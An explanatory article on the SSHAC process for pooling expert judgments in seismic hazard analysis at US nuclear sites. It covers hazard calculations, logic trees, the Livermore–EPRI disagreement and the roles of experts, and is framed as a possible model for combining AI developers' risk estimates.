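# Expert Elicitation of Earthquake Hazard at Nuclear Sites as a Model for Pooling AI Developers' Risk Estimates

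## How earthquake hazard at a nuclear site is estimated

The SSHAC process is a procedure for combining the competing judgments of earthquake experts into a single probability distribution. It is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, seven specialists who began work in 1993 with sponsorship from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. Engineers must design a nuclear power plant or a waste repository for shaking so rare that there may be no record of it at the site, and experts who study the same geology disagree about how rare it is. Developers of advanced AI similarly disagree about the probability that a defined step, such as training or releasing a more capable system, will lead to a catastrophe, and they may have to decide whether to take it before anyone can settle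 the disagreement. Whether they could use the SSHAC process depends a good deal on the calculation it was designed for.

### From faults to a hazard curve

That calculation is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA). It estimates how often, per year, the shaking at a site will exceed each of a range of levels, usually expressed as accelerations in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. PSHA includes every earthquake that could matter to the site. In the older "deterministic" approach, which some countries still use, an analyst picks a few scenario earthquakes and calculates one level of shaking for each, without estimating how likely it is. PSHA goes back to a 1968 paper by C. Allin Cornell, who later sat on the committee. The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), set out the method's standard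 form.

Earth scientists start by dividing a map of the region around the site into seismic sources. A source may be a known fault or, where they can't tie earthquakes to particular faults, an area in which the next earthquake is equally likely to start anywhere.

Analysts then estimate how many earthquakes per year each source produces above a magnitude that matters for engineering, such as 5, and how that total splits between small and large events. For the split, they usually use the Gutenberg-Richter relationship, log₁₀ N = a − bm, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or greater and a and b are constants that analysts fit to the earthquake record. With b near 1, a typical value, each extra unit of magnitude cuts N about tenfold. Analysts cap the distribution at the largest magnitude they think the source can produce. Some faults seem to produce large earthquakes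 of similar size more often than this relationship would suggest from their small ones, and seismologists still disagree about which faults do so.

A ground-motion model predicts the shaking at the site from the earthquake's magnitude, its distance and a few other variables. Real recordings scatter widely around any such prediction, so the model has to give a distribution. The logarithm of the shaking closely follows a bell curve. Half of all earthquakes of a given magnitude and distance exceed the median prediction, about 16% exceed a level one standard deviation higher, and 2.3% exceed a level two standard deviations higher. Cornell's first version left this scatter out. According to the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012), some practitioners kept leaving it out long after others had corrected the omission, and so grossly underestimated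 the hazard.

The last step adds everything up:

λ(a) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∬ P(A > a | m, r) fᵢ(r | m) fᵢ(m) dr dm

- a is a chosen level of shaking, and A is the shaking that an earthquake actually produces at the site.
- λ(a) is the mean number of times per year that the shaking exceeds a.
- i runs over the seismic sources, and νᵢ is the yearly number of earthquakes above the threshold magnitude in source i.
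- m is magnitude and r is distance from the site.
- fᵢ(m) is the probability density of magnitudes in source i, and fᵢ(r | m) is the density of distances for earthquakes of magnitude m.
- P(A > a | m, r) is the fraction of earthquakes of magnitude m at distance r whose shaking exceeds a. It equals 1 − Φ((ln a − g(m, r))/σ), where g(m, r) is the ground-motion model's mean prediction of ln A, σ is the standard deviation of the scatter and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution.

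The double integral is the share of a source's earthquakes that shake the site harder than a. Multiplying this share by νᵢ gives the yearly number of such earthquakes from that source, and the sum adds these numbers across all the sources.

NRC works through a small piece of this sum with round numbers, using one square kilometre of a source and a target of 0.2g. In the example, earthquakes of the smallest magnitude in the study happen there 0.5 times a year. They reach 0.2g at the site only when the shaking is at least two standard deviations above the median, which has a probability of 0.023, so they contribute 0.5 × 0.023 = 0.0115 exceedances a year. Earthquakes of magnitude 6.4 happen only 0.02 times a year, but their median shaking is 0.2g, so half of them exceed the target and they contribute about as much, 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. The analyst then adds the contributions from other magnitudes,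 squares and sources, out to perhaps 300 km, and repeats the calculation for 0.3g, 0.4g and so on. Plotting the annual frequency of exceedance against the level of shaking gives the hazard curve.

If exceedances occur independently at a steady average rate of λ(a) per year (a Poisson process), the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λ(a)t). When λ(a)t is small, this nearly equals λ(a)t, which is why seismologists use "annual frequency" and "annual probability" interchangeably.

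### Which frequencies count, and what the law requires

Nuclear design uses the end of the hazard curve where shaking is strongest and rarest. US plants are designed for a level of shaking that is exceeded with an annual frequency between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The 1-in-10,000 level has about one chance in 200 of being exceeded in any 50 years. Because instrumental earthquake catalogues go back little more than a century at best, estimates of such rare shaking depend heavily on models, even with historical and geological evidence that reaches further back.

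The federal siting rule, 10 CFR 100.23 (current text in eCFR's *Geologic and seismic siting criteria*), requires an applicant to determine the "Safe Shutdown Earthquake Ground Motion", the shaking through which safety equipment has to keep working. It describes uncertainties as inherent in such estimates and requires the applicant to address them through an appropriate analysis, "such as a probabilistic seismic hazard analysis or suitable sensitivity analyses". The rule therefore allows PSHA but does not require it, and it does not mention the SSHAC process.

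NRC's *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), usually cited as Regulatory Guide 1.208, details a method that the agency's staff accept. Applicants may use another method if they show that it supports the findings needed for a license. The NRC method starts from a performance target, which is a mean annual probability of 1 in 100,000 that an earthquake will push a structure to the onset of significant inelastic deformation. At that point the structure starts to bend permanently but is still well short of collapse. Because engineers also build in margin, the shaking they design for can be somewhat more frequent than the damage they want to avoid, which accounts for the range of design frequencies. A separate federal requirement is that the design assume a peak acceleration of at least 0.1g at foundation level, even where earthquakes are rare.

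Regulatory Guide 1.208 also addresses disagreement. For sites east of the Rocky Mountains, where earthquakes have no clear association with known geological structures, NRC wants the analysis to include credible alternative source models, weighted by relative confidence in each. The guide also recommends following the SSHAC committee's guidelines as far as possible. The current version is NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018. These guidelines are not binding either. NRC expects a study that follows them to be reviewed faster and to be more likely to be accepted, but does not guarantee it.

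These requirements apply to existing plants as well as new ones. After the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, the NRC asked every US power reactor licensee to re-evaluate its site with a PSHA that met present-day standards.

### Chance and ignorance

The formula for λ(a) would give a single curve if the analyst knew the sources, the rates and the ground-motion model, but no analyst does. Practitioners therefore distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty.

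Aleatory variability is the randomness that would remain even if the model were right. It includes when the next earthquake occurs, how large it is, where on the source it starts and how far the shaking departs from the median. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model or parameter value is right, and more evidence can reduce it. Budnitz and colleagues imagine an analyst who has several thousand years of earthquake records and of recordings at the site itself. Epistemic uncertainty would almost disappear, but the strongest shaking in the coming year would still be a matter of chance.

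Analysts partly choose where the boundary lies, because scatter that looks random in a simple ground-motion model may depend on a variable that a better model includes. Veneziano argued in 1994 that the distinction is ambiguous for geological hazards and that only the total uncertainty matters to a decision. Budnitz and colleagues accept that formal decision theory uses the total, and that the two labels do not mark fundamentally different kinds of thing. They defend the distinction mostly on practical grounds, because keeping the two apart forces analysts to ask whether a model's assumptions hold, what the alternatives are and how well they know its parameter values.

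Their best evidence comes from a different nuclear problem. A group of experts assigned probabilities to five possible values of the internal pressure at which the containment building of the Peach Bottom 2 reactor would fail. Each expert had a somewhat different idea of what the probabilities meant. A probability might have been a degree of belief that one of the five pressures was the true one, or the fraction of times the building would fail at that pressure if the same accident happened many times. The group eventually judged the random variation in failure pressure to be small and dropped it. Had they kept it, each expert should have been asked what the fractions were and how sure they were of them. Pooling the answers without settling this first would have mixed statements about two different quantities, and no one could have detected the error from the numbers alone.

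NRC also notes a third kind of uncertainty, which the researcher Elms has called ontological. It comes from events that the analysts did not consider possible. No calculation can include it, and NRC treats it mainly as a reminder that people tend to underestimate how much they do not know.

### Logic trees and families of curves

PSHA deals with aleatory variability inside the integral and usually represents epistemic uncertainty with a logic tree, a branching diagram of alternative models and values. Each point of disagreement is a node, and each candidate answer is a branch with a weight that expresses the analysts' confidence in it. The weights at a node add up to one. For example, a node for the largest magnitude a fault can produce might have branches at 6.8, 7.0 and 7.3 with weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Much of the SSHAC process exists to discipline how experts arrive at these weights.

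The analyst then runs the full hazard calculation for every path through the tree. Two maps of the sources, three maximum magnitudes and four ground-motion models give 24 paths, and therefore 24 hazard curves. If the weights at one node do not depend on the choices at another, the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. For example, a path with weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.25 at its nodes has an overall weight of 0.075.

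Treating these products as probabilities assumes that the branches at a node exclude one another and together cover all the possibilities. NRC acknowledges that this is hard to achieve, since rival ground-motion models often draw on the same recordings and so overlap. Analysts also misuse the tree by including random variation in it. The depths of future earthquakes vary from one event to the next, so they belong in the integral, but studies commonly show them as branches, as if there were one true depth.

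The tree produces a family of weighted curves, which analysts summarize at each level of shaking. At 0.3g, for example, they rank the annual frequencies from all the paths. The median is the frequency with half the total weight below it. The 85th percentile has 85% of the weight below it, so a reader who accepts the tree should be 85% confident that the true frequency is lower. The mean hazard is the weighted average over all the paths. Connecting the medians across all levels of shaking gives the median hazard curve, and connecting the means gives the mean hazard curve.

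The choice between the mean and the median matters because frequencies on different branches can differ by factors of ten or more, and the large ones raise the mean but barely change the median. US plant design normally uses the mean, so a minority view that the hazard is high affects what engineers build. This sensitivity to high estimates also makes the mean less stable. Two large studies of the eastern United States in the 1980s produced mean curves that differed significantly at most sites, while their median curves were much closer.

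### Two rates and one average

Budnitz and colleagues use a simple example to show what an average can leave out. An analyst assigns probability 0.4 to an event happening 0.01 times a year and probability 0.6 to it happening 0.001 times a year. These probabilities are epistemic, meaning that one of the rates is right but the analyst does not know which.

The chance of at least one event in 50 years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, if the higher rate is right, and 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%, if the lower one is. Weighting these chances by 0.4 and 0.6 gives about 19%. Averaging the rates first slightly overstates the result. The mean rate is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0046 a year, which gives about 21%.

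| Period | Chance if the rate is 0.01 | Chance if the rate is 0.001 | Weighted average of the two chances | Chance from the mean rate, 0.0046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.46% | 0.46% |
| 50 years | 39% | 4.9% | 19% | 21% |
| 500 years | 99% | 39% | 63% | 90% |

The 19% is correct. The mean rate gives the right expected number of events, 0.23 in 50 years, but most of those events come from the case where the higher rate is right, and in that case some 50-year periods would contain two or three. A second event adds to the expected number but not to the chance of at least one, so the shortcut gives too high a chance. The error is negligible over a single year, so the shortcut does no harm at the tiny annual frequencies of nuclear design, but over 500 years the error is very large.

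Even the correct 19% leaves out how far apart the analyst's two scenarios are. If a hundred separate sites all shared the same unknown rate, about 39 of them would have an event within 50 years under the higher rate and about 5 under the lower one. Neither scenario has an expected count of 19. Budnitz and colleagues call it "incomplete" to give a decision maker only the average when epistemic uncertainty is very large, because high values can dominate an average even when they are very unlikely. In their example, the higher rate supplies 0.004 of the mean of 0.0046, or 87%, although the analyst thinks that rate is probably wrong. Replacing it with a rate of 0.1 that has a probability of only 0.04 would leave the contribution at 0.004. The median would be 0.001 in both cases.

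They recommend reporting both rates with their probabilities. A decision maker who sees both can tell that the answer depends on a single unresolved question, and may prefer to delay the decision and pay for research on that question, an option the committee mentions. Waiting to see whether an event occurs would resolve the question only slowly. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, 50 years without an event would lower the probability of the higher rate only from 0.40 to 0.30.

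## Why two studies of the same reactor sites disagreed

In the 1980s the NRC and the US nuclear industry each paid for a PSHA of reactor sites in the eastern United States. The two groups of analysts used much the same evidence, but at several sites their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred or more. The SSHAC process grew out of the effort to explain these differences.

The US Geological Survey had reconsidered whether an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen again there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard, and in 1982 it advised the NRC to look into the likelihood. So the NRC funded the government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 sites with operating plants east of the Rocky Mountains. According to Sobel's 1994 report for the agency, *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine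 Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, the NRC also recommended that the industry do an independent study, to give the utilities a coordinated position and the regulator something to compare with Livermore's results. A consortium of utilities then funded a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which covered 56 of the same sites.

### How each study used its experts

Livermore consulted its experts individually. Eleven each drew a map of source zones and estimated how often earthquakes of different magnitudes occur in each zone. Another five each supplied several ground-motion models. According to NRC, they worked from written questionnaires, with help from the project's leaders by letter, telephone and one-to-one meetings. They received whatever data they asked for, but they held no workshops and were not encouraged to discuss their answers with one another. Livermore kept their answers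 anonymous. It then formed all 55 possible pairs of one source expert and one ground-motion expert, and calculated a distribution of hazard for each pair by drawing values at random from the two experts' inputs.

EPRI put its source experts into six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist. The teams shared one database and attended workshops on the data and the competing hypotheses, and project staff then interviewed each team. For ground motion, EPRI's own analysts built a weighted combination of models instead of using a panel. In both studies, the experts received only limited feedback on what their answers implied for the hazard.

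### How far apart the results were

The two studies ranked the sites in much the same order of hazard but disagreed on absolute levels, which matter for design. The National Research Council (1997), which advises the US government on science, reported differences of "two or more orders of magnitude" at several sites. Livermore's mean hazard estimates were consistently higher.

The medians were closer, though still far apart at some sites. The National Research Council's *Introduction* to the same review compares the curves at three widely separated sites. Livermore's median was well above EPRI's at two of them, and its band between the 15th and 85th percentiles was much wider.

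An analyst who gives the same median hazard but a wider uncertainty band reports a much higher mean. Suppose two studies agree on the median, and the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve in both. If the 85th percentile is five times the median, the mean is about 3.3 times the median. If the 85th percentile is ten times the median, the mean is about 12 times the median.

### Asking the same experts again

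Livermore's first explanation, in 1987, was that the two groups had counted earthquakes from different minimum magnitudes and used different ground-motion models, and that only Livermore had corrected for local site conditions. The National Research Council accepted that these differences accounted for the different results, but pointed out that they did not explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs.

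In 1992 and 1993 Livermore went back to its experts with different questions. In the original study it had asked the source experts for a and b, the constants in the Gutenberg-Richter relationship log₁₀ N = a − bm, and for the uncertainty in each. But the two constants are linked, because an expert who is fairly sure how many small earthquakes a zone produces can only raise b by raising a as well. NRC identifies the missing correlation between a and b as an important cause of the disagreement between the studies.

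Suppose an expert knows the yearly number of magnitude 4 earthquakes exactly and puts b at 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Since a = log₁₀ N(4) + 4b, the standard deviation of a is 0.4. At magnitude 7, the expert's real uncertainty in log₁₀ N is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, or a factor of 2. If a computer draws a and b independently, the uncertainty becomes √(0.4² + 0.7²) = 0.81, or a factor of 6.4. The median number of magnitude 7 earthquakes stays the same, but the mean is about 4.4 times as high (again assuming bell curves), even though the expert's beliefs have not changed.

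For the new round, Livermore replaced the questionnaires with individual interviews. Beforehand, it sent each source expert the earthquake rates observed in the record and the rates implied by that expert's earlier values of a and b. In the interview, it asked for a median and bounds on the number of earthquakes at magnitude 3.75 and at a magnitude three-quarters of the way from 3.75 to the expert's best estimate of the largest possible earthquake. The uncertainty in every expert's rates shrank significantly at all magnitudes, while the preferred values hardly changed. Sobel reports that these changes alone cut the mean hazard at 0.2g by a factor of about 5.

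This is a fairly clean test because the same experts kept their old maps of source zones and gave much the same best estimates. The main change was that Livermore now asked them about quantities they could check against the record.

The causes of the disagreement are harder to separate for ground motion. One of the five experts had given estimates well outside the range of the other four, and NRC describes the effect on the mean as significant. In Sobel's sensitivity tests, updating all the ground-motion inputs lowered the mean at 0.2g by a factor of between 1 and 10, depending on the site. Only part of that reduction can be attributed to the outlier, because Livermore had also changed the questions and held a workshop on the latest research before interviewing the group. It now asked for the shaking at set magnitudes and distances, such as magnitude 5.0 at 10 km, and merged the answers into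 one composite model. Still, the outlier probably made little difference at sites where the factor was near 1. The questions about earthquake rates distorted the results at least as much at many sites, although the outlier became the better-known problem.

Together the revisions lowered the mean at 0.2g by a factor of 5 to 30, and the medians fell too. Sobel tabulates the new estimates for each plant, and four of them appear below, with frequencies in exceedances per million years.

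| Site | Mean at 0.25g | Median at 0.25g | Mean ÷ median at 0.25g | Mean ÷ median at 1g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 72.7 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 10 |
| Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania | 70.6 | 18.1 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Bellefonte, Alabama | 79.4 | 35.7 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Big Rock Point, Michigan | 23.1 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

Even after the revision, the means depended heavily on how unsure the experts were. Arkansas and Bellefonte have similar means at 0.25g, but Bellefonte's median is more than twice Arkansas's. Greater uncertainty at Arkansas raises its mean enough to offset most of that difference. The gap between the mean and the median also grows as the shaking gets stronger.

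Accounts differ on how much of the original disagreement remained. The National Research Council wrote that the gap in the means had shrunk from orders of magnitude to "small factors" and called this satisfactory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stresses that Livermore's means stayed systematically higher at annual frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the range that usually contributes most to a plant's seismic risk. Both accounts can be true. Sobel found the largest remaining differences at sites with few earthquakes and at sites on soil. The gap at soil sites suggests that a technical difference remained, since only Livermore had originally corrected for site conditions. The convergence shows that Livermore's higher estimates had depended a good deal on how it put its questions, but it doesn't show that the lower estimates were right.

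### The committee's diagnosis

Livermore reached these findings as the three sponsors were assembling the committee. Some sponsors and participants wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it chose to recommend a better method for future studies and did not carry out what it called a "forensic-type" examination of past errors. It wanted a method whose results would stay stable for five to ten years unless significant new evidence appeared. The sponsors also wanted different organizations to get comparable results when they applied the method independently.

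In the abstract of their 1997 report, Budnitz and colleagues say their most important conclusion is that PSHA results differ for "procedural rather than technical" reasons. Elsewhere in the report, they write more carefully that differences in both inputs and procedures were among the key reasons for the gap between the two studies, and that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged. The evidence from Livermore supports the more careful version.

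They list six faults in earlier studies that had used several experts:

- Experts, analysts and stakeholders shared responsibility for the combined result so loosely that nobody clearly owned it.
- Experts had too little structured argument face to face, so they could not challenge one another properly or clear up disagreements that came from misunderstanding. Some felt cut off from the final results.
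- Most project teams decided in advance to weight all the experts equally, without checking whether the conditions that justify equal weights held.
- Project teams did not settle whether the result should represent the panel or the wider scientific community.
- They handled outliers awkwardly or not at all.
- They gave experts too little chance to see what their estimates implied and to revise them before the analysis was final.

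The committee does not say which study had which fault. The second fault applies much more to Livermore than to EPRI, which had used teams and workshops. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) add in *Use of Technical Expert Panels* that earlier studies had confused the experts' roles, so one person might argue for a model while also judging it against competing models.

The 1998 article also defines an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. Its example is an expert in a past study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale of earthquake effects, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a small panel with equal weights, one indefensibly high estimate like this can swamp all the others. Under this definition, however,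 the colleagues who disagree with an expert judge that expert's reasoning, so someone who was right for reasons the field had not yet accepted could also count as an outlier.

### The National Research Council's review

The NRC had asked the National Research Council to review the committee's work while it was under way. The Council's panel had ten members, including Veneziano, the critic of the distinction between aleatory variability and epistemic uncertainty. The panel met with the committee three times in 1993 and 1994, sent comments on a draft in 1995 and published its review in 1997.

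The panel agreed with the committee that procedure is important. In the National Research Council's *Summary and Conclusions*, the panel welcomed the separation of experts' roles and was "favorably impressed" by the idea of a technical facilitator-integrator (TFI), the person or small group who leads an expert panel and is responsible for the combined result. The committee had tried the TFI approach in two workshops on ground motion. The panel thought the report's main message was that careful choice of experts and skillful facilitation improve a study. It also doubted that formulas for combining experts' views were any better than judgment.

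The National Research Council panel raised substantial objections, and the committee and later guidance met only some of them. In its *Letter Report of the Panel on Seismic Hazard Evaluation, March 1995* (1995), the panel worried that the TFI could become a "super expert" with power to overrule everyone else, and it asked the committee to remove the word "consensus" from the title of the committee's report. The committee removed the word and wrote in the final report that the TFI is not a super-expert. But it kept the TFI responsible for the combined distribution and allowed the TFI to use unequal weights in rare cases, which left part of the panel's concern unresolved.

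The panel had also asked the committee to show how each recommendation followed from past studies. In 1997 the panel complained that the details were still missing and that the committee's report cited no earlier hazard studies except Livermore's and EPRI's. NRC later conceded that the committee had made its recommendations "largely in the abstract". The agency's 2012 guidelines partly filled this gap with a history of earlier studies and lessons from 2008 workshops on projects that had used the SSHAC process.

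Critics also complained about cost and complexity. The committee had described four levels of study but spent most of its effort on the most elaborate, Level 4, in which a TFI leads a panel. The National Research Council expected sponsors to use Level 4 only for major critical facilities, and criticized the committee for not describing simpler methods for other buildings. The 2012 guidelines set out the steps of a Level 3 study, in which a technical team builds the model without a formal panel, but gave little help to anyone who wanted a simpler study.

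The committee had asked experts to judge what the whole informed scientific community thinks, but the panel was "not sure" that experts can do this. Current guidelines instead call for the range of technically defensible interpretations, which experts can debate directly. These are the models and values that survive challenges to their evidence and reasoning.

The panel's deepest disagreement was about how to report uncertainty. Its report, the National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty*, compares two ways of modeling a region whose faults nobody has mapped. One analyst treats earthquakes as equally likely anywhere in the region, so their location is random. Another assumes faults in fixed but unknown places, so the uncertainty about location comes from lack of knowledge. Both get about the same mean hazard, but the second gets a much wider family of hazard curves and a different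 median. If the panel is right, close medians are weaker evidence that Livermore and EPRI agreed than they seem, because a median depends partly on how the analysts chose to represent their uncertainty.

The panel suggested giving decision makers the mean hazard curve from each expert's evaluation. They could then see how the decision would change if a different expert made it, without anyone having to label every uncertainty as one of the two kinds. The panel admitted that today's spread among experts is only a rough proxy for how far the estimate might move in future, which is what matters to an owner who may face an expensive retrofit. Later NRC guidance did not adopt the proposal and kept the two kinds of uncertainty separate.

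## Separating advocates from evaluators

The SSHAC process separates the experts who argue for models from those who judge them, to avoid the confusion of roles that the committee had found in earlier studies. NRC's 2018 guidelines list clearly defined roles first among the five features that every SSHAC study must have, and they limit what each participant may do.

### Who may do what

The sponsor is the organization that pays for the study and uses it in its safety case or license application. It chooses how elaborate the study will be, specifies the results it needs and sets a schedule that leaves enough time for the work. Once the project has begun, the sponsor "should not intervene in any way", except to announce changes in the schedule or deliverables and to answer questions. Its staff may watch the workshops. The sponsor still has some indirect influence, because it appoints the project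 manager, who picks the chair of the review panel and helps pick the technical leaders, and because it decides whether to pay for new data the evaluators want.

The project manager runs the budget, contracts and schedule, and is the point of contact for the sponsor, the review panel and the technical teams. The manager attends every workshop and formal working meeting but leaves specialist questions to the technical leaders.

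A resource expert knows a particular set of data, such as a region's earthquake catalog, and explains to the evaluators where it came from and what its limits are. Resource experts may describe a model neutrally, but they may not promote one or interpret their data in terms of hazard.

A proponent expert argues for adopting a particular model in the study, either their own or someone else's. Proponents must defend the model against challenges and disclose its assumptions and weaknesses. They take no part in weighting the alternatives and do not own the final model.

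Evaluator experts do the weighting. In a Level 3 study they form technical integration (TI) teams, usually one for seismic sources and one for ground motion. They question the other experts, test models against observations where they can, and build the logic tree. They may leave out any model if they document their reasons. They must not speak for their employers, and they must be willing to criticize models they developed themselves. Each team's leader, the TI lead, must remove any member who will not stop taking sides.

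Only Level 4 studies, in which several experts or small teams each build their own model, have a technical facilitator-integrator (TFI). The TFI, who is not allowed to act as an evaluator, makes sure that they all see the same evidence and challenge one another, and then combines their models.

Earthquake science is a small field, so a good evaluator may well have published one of the rival models. NRC therefore lets a TI team member argue for a model at a designated point in the study, provided that everyone present knows about the change of role and the member then returns to being impartial. NRC says that people who switched roles this way have openly discussed the weaknesses of their own models and sometimes advised against using them, but it does not say how often this happened.

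In *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs*, a US Geological Survey review of the first such studies, Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009) report that practitioners disagreed about whether experts can stop being advocates. Hanks and colleagues observe that quite a few earth scientists have made their names by insisting that they are right and others are wrong, and that such people do well as proponents but often fail as evaluators.

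Julian Bommer served on the ground-motion panel of PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear plants. He told the reviewers that none of the panel's members had been proponents of ground-motion models, so the conflict never arose. He thought that replacing any one of them with certain other European seismologists could have "completely sabotaged the process". PEGASOS is therefore evidence that the roles work when evaluators have no model of their own to defend, but it is a weak test of whether a committed advocate can become an impartial judge.

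Hanks and colleagues argue that a panel of evaluators need not mirror the spread of opinion in the field, because its members set aside the views they came with. If they don't, the choice of evaluators partly determines the panel's answer.

### A Level 3 study from start to finish

The project manager writes a project plan with the project technical integrator, who coordinates the source and ground-motion teams. The plan covers the study's purpose, the roles, the schedule and the results the sponsor will receive. Once the sponsor approves it, only significant new information should change it. NRC also wants the sponsor's engineers to settle technical definitions early, including the smallest earthquake magnitude used in the calculation, which Livermore and EPRI had set differently.

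A database manager then collects papers, maps, earthquake catalogs and unpublished reports in one place for every evaluator to use. The teams record everything they consider, including the data they decide not to use. If they find an important gap, the sponsor can pay for new fieldwork. The US Department of Energy did so during an update of a volcanic hazard study for the planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The update paused for a year of drilling and was completed in 2008. New data do not always narrow the uncertainty, since they sometimes reveal that the earlier estimates were too confident.

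Workshops typically last three to five days and bring together 25 to 50 people, many of them observers. Workshop 1 deals with data. The technical integration (TI) leads begin by showing which uncertainties change the hazard most, so that the discussion focuses on data that could affect the result. Resource experts then present those data. They tend to start interpreting the data as well, and the TI leads have to defer most of that to the next workshop. NRC acknowledges that the line between data and interpretation is blurred. For example, a seismic reflection profile, an image of rock layers made with sound waves, may be raw or may already include someone's judgment about where the faults are.

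In Workshop 2, proponents defend rival models. The TI leads try to schedule competing answers to the same question one after another. The evaluators cross-examine the proponents and ask how uncertain their interpretations are and how much support those interpretations have among other specialists. If a proponent cannot come, the TI lead should present that person's model. The leads also help weak speakers, so that the evaluators do not judge a model by its presentation.

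The teams build their own models in closed working meetings, mostly held between workshops. NRC suggests at least four formal meetings, usually of three to five days each, and one or two members of the review panel may attend. Evaluators can rarely just choose among published models, because the literature almost never contains a complete source model for the site and ground-motion models from other regions need adjusting. NRC therefore expects the evaluators to build new models without becoming proponents of them. The separation of roles is probably hardest to maintain at this stage, because the evaluators now have their own work to defend.

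Each team turns its preliminary model into a logic tree and sends the branches and weights to a hazard analyst in a short "hazard input document". The document leaves out the reasons for the weights because the analyst does not need them. The analyst calculates the hazard and works out how much each branch affects the mean hazard and the overall uncertainty.

The teams present their preliminary models and these results at Workshop 3. The review panel only observes the technical sessions of the first two workshops, but at this one it can question the teams directly. NRC wants the teams to use the results to decide where to focus their remaining effort, not to trim a model because they dislike its effect on the hazard. If they revise their models heavily after the workshop, they may need another round of feedback.

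The teams then finalize their models and explain them to the review panel. The analyst runs the final hazard calculation, and the teams write the report.

### The other three levels

All four levels aim to represent the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations. They differ in how many people take part and how those people interact.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
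|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds the model | A TI team of about two people | A small TI team | TI teams, usually of five or more people each | For each subject, 5 to 10 experts or 4 to 6 small teams build separate models, and a TFI combines them |
| Contact with outside experts | Little or none | Individual calls, meetings or emails | Workshops | Workshops |
| Feedback before the final model | Reviewers' comments | Preliminary hazard results and reviewers' comments | Workshop 3 | Workshop 3, where the experts also question one another |

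A Level 1 team relies mainly on the literature. A Level 2 team also contacts resource and proponent experts, and must get their written confirmation that its record of the conversations is accurate. The largest increase in effort is from Level 2 to Level 3, but a sponsor can choose an intermediate option by adding a workshop to a Level 2 study. NRC also insists that a study does not qualify as Level 1 just because it is simple. Most seismic hazard studies would not qualify at any level, because they lack some of the basic requirements.

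In a Level 3 study, the members of a TI team argue with one another until they agree on a single logic tree. In a Level 4 study, each expert defends their judgments mostly in separate meetings with the TFI. Hanks and colleagues saw an advantage in Level 4, because several separate attempts to represent the field give more confidence than one. The NRC now regards the two levels as giving a regulator equal assurance, and Level 3 has become the usual choice for US nuclear plants.

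The sponsor chooses the level, preferably after talking to the regulator. The sponsor weighs how dangerous the facility is, how complex and disputed the science is, how concerned the public is, and how much time and money are available. NRC expects higher levels to be more likely to capture the full range of defensible views, but it describes its comparison of the levels as subjective and based on experience.

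### How the process differs from classical elicitation

In classical expert elicitation, an analyst asks experts narrow questions about uncertain quantities and records their answers as probabilities. The analyst assumes that the experts already have answers in mind, so the main difficulty is choosing knowledgeable people and asking them clear questions. The analyst also wants the experts to be independent of one another. Livermore's original study was close to this approach.

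The SSHAC process is designed for experts who still have a lot to learn. Hanks and colleagues point out that experts in their own models can be surprisingly ignorant of other models, and may not know which parts of their subject affect the hazard. The evaluators therefore study the same data, hear the rival arguments and see what their preliminary estimates imply before they settle on final ones. Hanks and colleagues thought the difference between this and collecting experts' existing views was so important that they advised against calling the process "expert elicitation", though the NRC still describes it as a structured approach to "eliciting the judgments of experts".

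The two approaches also document experts' judgments differently. NRC's 1996 guidance for the radioactive waste program asked for full documentation of each expert's first answers and the reasons for any later change. The Department of Energy declined to follow this in its update of the Yucca Mountain volcanic study, because experts who must explain every change may become reluctant to change their minds. NRC now recommends that TI teams not document their preliminary models in detail in the project report. This probably makes revision easier, but makes it harder for outsiders to trace how far the discussions moved the evaluators, and in which direction.

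Interaction has another drawback. Similar estimates from five experts who have never met are some evidence that the experts are right, but that evidence is weaker if the five have spent months persuading one another, because they may share a mistake. The argument for interaction is that independent experts can also be wrong for avoidable reasons, such as misreading a question or not knowing about a data set.

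It is hard to tell how much debate itself helps. Better questions and individual feedback corrected Livermore's earthquake rates without any debate among the experts. A SSHAC study also provides feedback, which may explain some of the improvement that practitioners credit to interaction.

### Safeguards against bias

NRC lists five biases that commonly affect experts:

- Overconfidence is underestimating one's own uncertainty.
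- Anchoring is staying too close to an initial number or model when new information arrives.
- Availability is favoring whatever is recent, dramatic or familiar, including models by people one knows.
- Coherence is overrating the likelihood of an event because there is a good story behind it.
- Ignoring conditioning events is relying on assumptions without stating them.

The TI leads warn the evaluators about these biases throughout the study and press them for the reasons behind their judgments. NRC writes that research has found simply making experts aware of biases to be the most effective remedy, but it does not name the research. The process also has other safeguards. All the evaluators get all the data, the scientists who proposed controversial models come to defend them, and the teams have to justify every weight and every exclusion.

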